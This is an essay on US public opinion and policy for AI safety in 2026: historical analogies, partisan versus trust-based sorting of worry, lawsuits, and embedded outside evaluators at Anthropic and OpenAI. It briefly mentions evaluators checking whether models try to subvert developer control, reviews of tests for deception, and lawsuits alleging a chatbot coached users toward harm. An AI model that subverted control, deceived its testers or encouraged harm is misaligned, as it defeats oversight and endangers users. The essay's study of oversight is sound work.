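Using AI more hasn't reassured Americans. A Quinnipiac University poll found in March 2026 that use had risen while views of AI had become more negative. Gallup found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among people under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, according to TechRadar (2026).

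Familiarity may still calm some fears. A person who uses a chatbot every day learns whether it makes mistakes in her emails, but very little about whether a much more capable system would obey people. Contact with AI at work may increase opposition. Jain found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries except software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

A frightening accident with few victims may have only a mild lasting effect on opinion, as Three Mile Island did. The Hugging Face attack may have had even less effect. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, although the attack and the companies' warnings came in between. But the question was about daily life, so people could have grown more worried about disasters without changing their answer.

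People drew opposite conclusions from the attack, as they did from Three Mile Island. Amodei cited it as a reason to slow down, and two days later Trump called the danger a hoax. An AI accident that killed people would be much harder to dismiss. Jain compares AI to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, when polls had not shown how strongly voters would react to losing the constitutional right to abortion.

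### How well each analogy fits

AI most resembles nuclear power. Opponents of both technologies fear a rare disaster, and both need large buildings that many people don't want nearby. The Atomic Energy Commission also had to both promote and regulate the nuclear industry, much as Trump's administration is now promoting AI while deciding how to control it. But reactors stay in one place and spread slowly, while AI has moved much faster. Amodei pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models that could hardly program four years earlier were by then writing most of the leading AI companies' software. A reactor accident is also a poor model for deliberate misuse. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing it on their own.

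Vaccines are the second-closest match, mainly because they show how quickly a party gap can open and how the party that trusts an agency more can change when the presidency does. The comparison fails because people worried about vaccines and people worried about AI want different things. Many vaccine opponents want the government to stop requiring something, while 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The government also hasn't required anyone to use AI, so no mandate has turned worry about it into a fight over personal freedom.

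GM food ranks third. People in both parties have distrusted the industry for decades without the parties taking sides. Some of the moral unease is also similar. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". But no president campaigned for GM crops the way Trump has for AI, and few shoppers thought a seed company might put them out of work.

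5G is the weakest analogy. It spread widely despite local opposition, and AI may do the same, but fear of 5G had little support from scientists and none from the companies that built it. A phone mast also does roughly what its engineers expect, but AI companies can't promise that of their most capable systems.

None of the four technologies is much of a precedent for the fear of losing work to AI. Reactors and GM crops changed some jobs, but neither threatened office workers, truck drivers and programmers at the same time. The arguments over factory automation and foreign trade are probably a better guide to that fear.

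## What would each kind of sorting mean for AI safety policy?

Most Americans want rules for AI, and they would probably still want them whether worry divided people by party or by institutional trust. The kind of division would matter more for which rules could pass, who enforced them and whether they lasted past an election.

Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026, and *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) suggests that this may end Congress's reluctance to regulate AI. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. If Democrats hold 51 Senate seats, they need nine Republicans to pass an ordinary bill and sixteen to override a veto. An override also takes 290 votes in the House. Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024 and gained more than 40 in November, so they would need as many as 34 Republicans.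 Any federal safety law before 2029 will therefore depend on Trump or on a sizeable part of his party.

### If worry sorts by trust

A coalition of distrustful people from both parties would be good at blocking legislation in Congress. The Senate's 99–1 vote against preempting state AI laws is the nearest thing to evidence for this, although many of those senators had other reasons. Passing a law would be harder, because a member who wants to break up the AI companies may not vote for a bill that licenses them.

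State officials can act without Congress, and some have gone to court. In June 2026 Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI over harm to children. In September Florida asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The judge had not ruled by mid-November. In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The states also want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values. If worry divides people by institutional trust, both Republican-run and Democratic-run states should keep filing suits like these.

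A rule that both parties support should survive a change of president, since neither party would gain much by repealing it. Public trust in the agency that enforces it might not last as well. Democrats and Republicans kept their views of vaccines while changing their views of the CDC, and they could likewise change their views of an AI agency while still supporting its rules. Nobody can test this analogy until such an agency exists.

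Compliance ought to be easier to get than it was for vaccines, because a vaccine mandate needs millions of people to cooperate and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. Voters can't defy a rule that makes companies test their models, but they can make the test pointless. If half the public assumes that the testers are corrupt whatever they find, a company has little to gain by passing or to lose by failing.

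### Would distrustful people believe a safety test?

The central difficulty with sorting by trust is that AI safety policy depends on expert judgment. Somebody has to decide whether a model is safe enough to train further or release, and the people who know how to do that work for companies, agencies, universities and a few nonprofits. Voters who distrust all of these institutions can still vote to block a data center, but they have no particular reason to accept an expert's judgment of an AI system, especially when the expert says it's safe.

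The November ballot results fit this worry, since general rules for approving projects did far worse than outright halts. But such rules are also duller and often weaker, so the results don't prove that voters rejected expert review.

Supporters of strict rules can reasonably reply that distrust is the reason to have binding rules and outside checks, since nobody needs an auditor for a company they trust. Florida, for example, asks in its motion for oversight by somebody other than OpenAI.

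The lawsuit that four nonprofits filed on 12 November 2026 is another. They want a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is as hostile to the companies as a populist would be, but it agrees with their executives about the danger ("Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong") and appeals to science and independent experts for support. The plaintiffs are professional campaigners, however, and someone who thinks the scientists are complicit wouldn't have made that appeal.

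Surveys of the public give the reply some support. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that in 2024 Americans of both parties overwhelmingly wanted guardrails for AI but had little confidence that government or industry would provide them, and that the same gap appeared in the autumn of 2025. Fathom also asked questions that stated the trade-offs, such as accountability even if companies faced liability, and verification even if innovation slowed. It reports that people still put trust and accountability first, a result that favors its own campaign for independent verification of AI.

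*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a wider review of North American and European polls, also found support for regulation alongside low to middling trust in companies and often in governments. People can evidently support regulation without much trust in the governments that would write it.

### What people want when they distrust companies or government

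For *Who is responsible?* (2024), David and colleagues asked 525 US adults how much responsibility citizens, technology companies and government each had for governing AI. Different kinds of trust went with different answers, so trust doesn't simply raise or lower support for regulation. People who assigned responsibility to government tended to have ethical concerns about AI.

*Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 to study trust in government, AI companies and the technology itself. People with more trust in government were more supportive of regulation, including slowing AI down and banning some systems, while people with more trust in AI companies were less supportive of restrictions.

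If that is right, distrust of companies makes people want restrictions on AI, but distrust of government makes them doubt the body that would impose those restrictions. The same people often feel both, so the effects would partly cancel out. That could help explain why, in Lundgren and Tallberg's study, trust in government affected who people wanted in charge of AI but hardly affected whether they wanted it regulated.

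The survey in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* suggests a way around the problem. In it, 2,000 US adults chose who should manage the most powerful AI systems. The options were the US government, another country's government, a company, a partnership between government and business, a partnership of several countries, or nobody. Respondents preferred the two partnerships, even though they also thought it very important for the United States to lead in AI. According to the paper, this suggests that many people trust bodies with several members. They may like the idea of members watching each other, or they may just like the word "partnership", which implies no specific commitments. We can't tell from the survey how they would feel about a real partnership with Chinese officials or OpenAI on its board.

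The reply holds up well for companies, because Americans who distrust them mostly want somebody else to check. It holds up less well for a federal agency, and the surveys don't show whether distrustful people would believe a particular test result. Researchers could find out by giving people the same finding and randomly varying who reported it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two AI companies have started a trial of outside checks. Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this would have been too late to catch the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on what a company does with a model, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, which an evaluator can check only from inside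 the company.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to see that material on the public's behalf. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

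METR published its first results three weeks later, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

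METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's version is narrower. In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators the same sort of employee-like access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI sets out protocols for employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication.

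Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control. They can publicly explain their working conditions and limits, which Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the deal. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Under a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

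Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks rather like a contractor.

Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups over time. Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

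A more basic objection is that METR may not be independent enough. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, whereas METR has only what Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, and that METR also has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR itself has disclosed connections that might require an accountant to step aside: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them.

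Gyges wrote before METR's November reports, which are some evidence against the claim that METR can't be a meaningful check. NPR says the report on research speed caused alarm in the field, and some people in it have called for new regulation. But experts who already know METR are easy to convince. Someone who starts out suspicious will learn that a group with friends in the industry judged the risk low and that the company blacked out most of the best evidence, and is unlikely to be reassured, however honest everyone has been.

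A law could let a public body choose the evaluators and rule on redactions. That would answer much of what Gyges says about Anthropic's control, but people would then have to trust the public body.

### How much trust each instrument needs

The table lists the seven rules roughly in order of how much public trust they require, from most to least. The order is based on how each rule works, because no poll seems to have compared all seven.

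| Instrument | Whom people have to trust | Main weakness if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing by an expert agency | The agency, every time it approves a model | A licence looks like a favor to a big company |
| Mandatory testing | Whoever writes, runs and grades the tests | A pass looks like a whitewash |
| Independent evaluators | The evaluators, and the company's honesty about what it shows them | Redactions look like a cover-up |
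| Disclosure | Officials who punish false statements, and experts who can read the documents | Most people can't judge what they are reading |
| Liability | Judges and juries | Payment comes after the harm |
| Moratorium | Almost nobody at first, then whoever decides when to end it | It may never end, or it may end for political reasons |
| Local veto | Neighbors and a council | It stops a building and leaves the AI system alone |

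Distrustful voters should find the options at the bottom of the table more attractive, and the landslide votes against data centers support this. Safety researchers mostly need the options at the top. If one town vetoes a data center, the computers go to another town and run the same model. Local officials also aren't well placed to judge the models. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52% of local elected officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt well enough informed.

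Liability could work as a compromise, since Americans who distrust every federal agency can still support lawsuits, but it gives companies too little incentive to prevent damage that exceeds what they are worth, because they can't lose more than that. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it about a tenth of the incentive it should have. Insurance wouldn't fill the gap. The nonprofits' complaint cites a stock market filing from that week in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

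A moratorium only delays the need for expert judgment. The nonprofits argue that the companies have engaged in unfair business practices and created a public nuisance, and a judge could rule on that without creating an agency. But if the judge granted the order, the companies would soon return to court to argue that a new model was safe, and the court would have to hear experts from both sides. The eight states' request would require expert judgment from the first day, because somebody would have to decide whether a self-improving model had human values.

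Voluntary slowdowns fare worst when the public is suspicious. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Two months later the nonprofits sued the same companies, plus Meta, for refusing to stop. Either suit could make executives nervous about promising restraint, even if it fails. A law requiring every company to slow down would largely remove the risk of being sued for an illegal agreement, because obeying a law isn't a deal between competitors. So even the companies that want to slow down have a reason to want a binding rule.

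### If worry sorts by party

If worry about AI divided people by party, voters could more easily tell who was responsible for AI policy, but Congress would pass fewer laws on it. With Trump in office and 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, a Democratic safety bill would fail even if every Democrat supported it. Democrats could pass one later if they held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and either had 60 Senate votes or were willing to change the Senate's rules.

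If worry about AI divided people by party, states would matter more and their policies would diverge. Hatz and colleagues found that Democratic and Republican local officials expected similar effects from AI but disagreed more about policy, and they warn that such a split could produce a patchwork of state laws. A patchwork can still protect people outside the states that regulate. Many of the leading companies are in California, whose 2025 law SB 53 required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a company is unlikely to build a separate, less careful model for states without such a law. But Congress could end that protection with a single law preempting state rules.

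A partisan rule may not last long if it is made by executive order. Joe Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. A later president could likewise revoke Trump's own order against state AI laws.

Laws are harder to undo. Congress passed Barack Obama's health care law in 2010 without a single Republican vote, and in 2017 a Republican president and Congress couldn't repeal it. The last attempt failed in the Senate by 51 votes to 49, though Republicans later removed the penalty for going without insurance. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to pass an AI law with one party's votes, but an AI law would have fewer defenders. Millions of people had insurance under the health care law and would have noticed losing it, while nobody notices a catastrophe that a safety test prevented.

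A hostile administration can weaken a law without repealing it by leaving jobs vacant, delaying the technical standards and declining to prosecute. A company that expects this has a reason to comply slowly and wait for the next election, and it can spend money on that election too. Partisan rules might therefore fail through poor compliance before anyone repeals them.

Party differences on regulation can shrink as well as grow. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, support for regulating AI among the local officials rose from 75% to 84% of Democrats and from 43% to 68% of Republicans, which narrowed the gap from 32 points to 16. This evidence is directly about AI, but it comes from before the parties' national leaders had taken such clear sides.

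### If worry stays broad

Broad worry may not be the best outcome for safety, even though very large majorities would share it. The main reason for doubt comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who argue that organised interests and political elites largely decide the result when the public doesn't rank an issue highly. In their group's survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A senator could vote for a mild bill, tell everyone the problem was solved and face no consequences for the bill's weakness.

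The industry wouldn't always win, since it lost the preemption vote even when few Americans cared much about AI. But overseeing a technology takes years of attention, much longer than the few days needed to stop a bill.

If worry about AI divides people by institutional trust, both Republican and Democratic states could pass laws, probably on narrow harms such as chatbots for children. Companies would then have a motive to ask Congress for one national rule. GM food is a precedent, because a weak federal label replaced Vermont's stronger one and hardly anybody lost an election over it. Congress might do the same for AI, but that is a guess from one case.

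A law that drew little public attention could last a long time because nobody would campaign against it, but it might also become outdated. The Federal Communications Commission was still using its 1996 limits on radio emissions 25 years later, when a court asked it to explain why. Radio waves hadn't changed much in that time, but AI models change within months. A test that Congress wrote into law in 2027 could be nearly useless by 2028, and an inattentive public wouldn't demand a new one.

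Compliance would depend largely on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic says it signed a White House accord under which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such promises change behavior. METR, for example, has desks at Anthropic. But they also let each company decide what it promised, and OpenAI interpreted its promise more narrowly than Altman had described it.

### Should one party own AI safety?

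Campaigners for stricter rules disagree about which outcome to aim for. Public First, a network that Anthropic helps fund, believes both parties have to treat the issue as their own. The AI Populists at Guardrails Alliance want to make the industry's money "politically toxic", as Gage quotes them, and want Democrats to be the party that stands up to it.

One reason to keep both parties involved is that until 2029 no safety law can pass without support from Trump or many Republicans, and those Republicans will find it harder to help if voting for AI safety means endorsing a Democratic slogan. Another is that advanced AI will outlast several presidents, and a safety rule gives only half the protection if half of them refuse to enforce it. Keeping both parties involved is possible because, among the public, Republicans and Democrats differ far less on whether safety comes first than on whether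 the government is doing enough.

Seeking support from both parties has drawbacks. A bill that both can accept may contain little, and cooperation can fail before a bill is released. In April 2026 the Democratic representative Sam Liccardo said he wouldn't co-sponsor a forthcoming AI bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Most of the Republicans that Public First backed in November also lost, which leaves the network with fewer Republican allies in Congress.

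The argument for making AI safety one party's issue is that strict rules need a committed sponsor. A party that has promised voters such rules will write the bill, hold the hearings and lose votes at the next election if it does nothing. When the parties share an issue, often neither is that committed. The argument is stronger because voters give AI low priority, and a fight between the parties would at least get their attention. The Affordable Care Act shows that a party can pass a large law on its own and keep most of it in place.

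The AI Populists may not want the law that safety researchers want. Gage describes them as objecting to who controls AI, rather than to the technology itself. Democrats could act on that view by breaking up or taxing companies without putting anyone in charge of testing whether a model will follow human instructions. One bill could cover both aims, but a party short of time would probably start with the one that got it elected.

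The better approach also depends on where the law would be passed. In a state where Democrats hold the governorship and the legislature, they can pass a law without Republican help, and waiting for it would only cause delay, but in Congress they need that help. Given the arguments available, one-party ownership of the issue makes most sense in states like California, and cross-party work in Washington.

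Campaigners can't separate the two, however, because Republicans in Washington watch what happens to one another. Both AI Populist groups spent money to defeat Jon Husted despite his bill on data centers' utilities. They may have had good reasons to prefer his opponent. Still, a Republican senator considering opposing Trump on AI would want to know what he'd gain by it, and Husted's experience would not encourage him.
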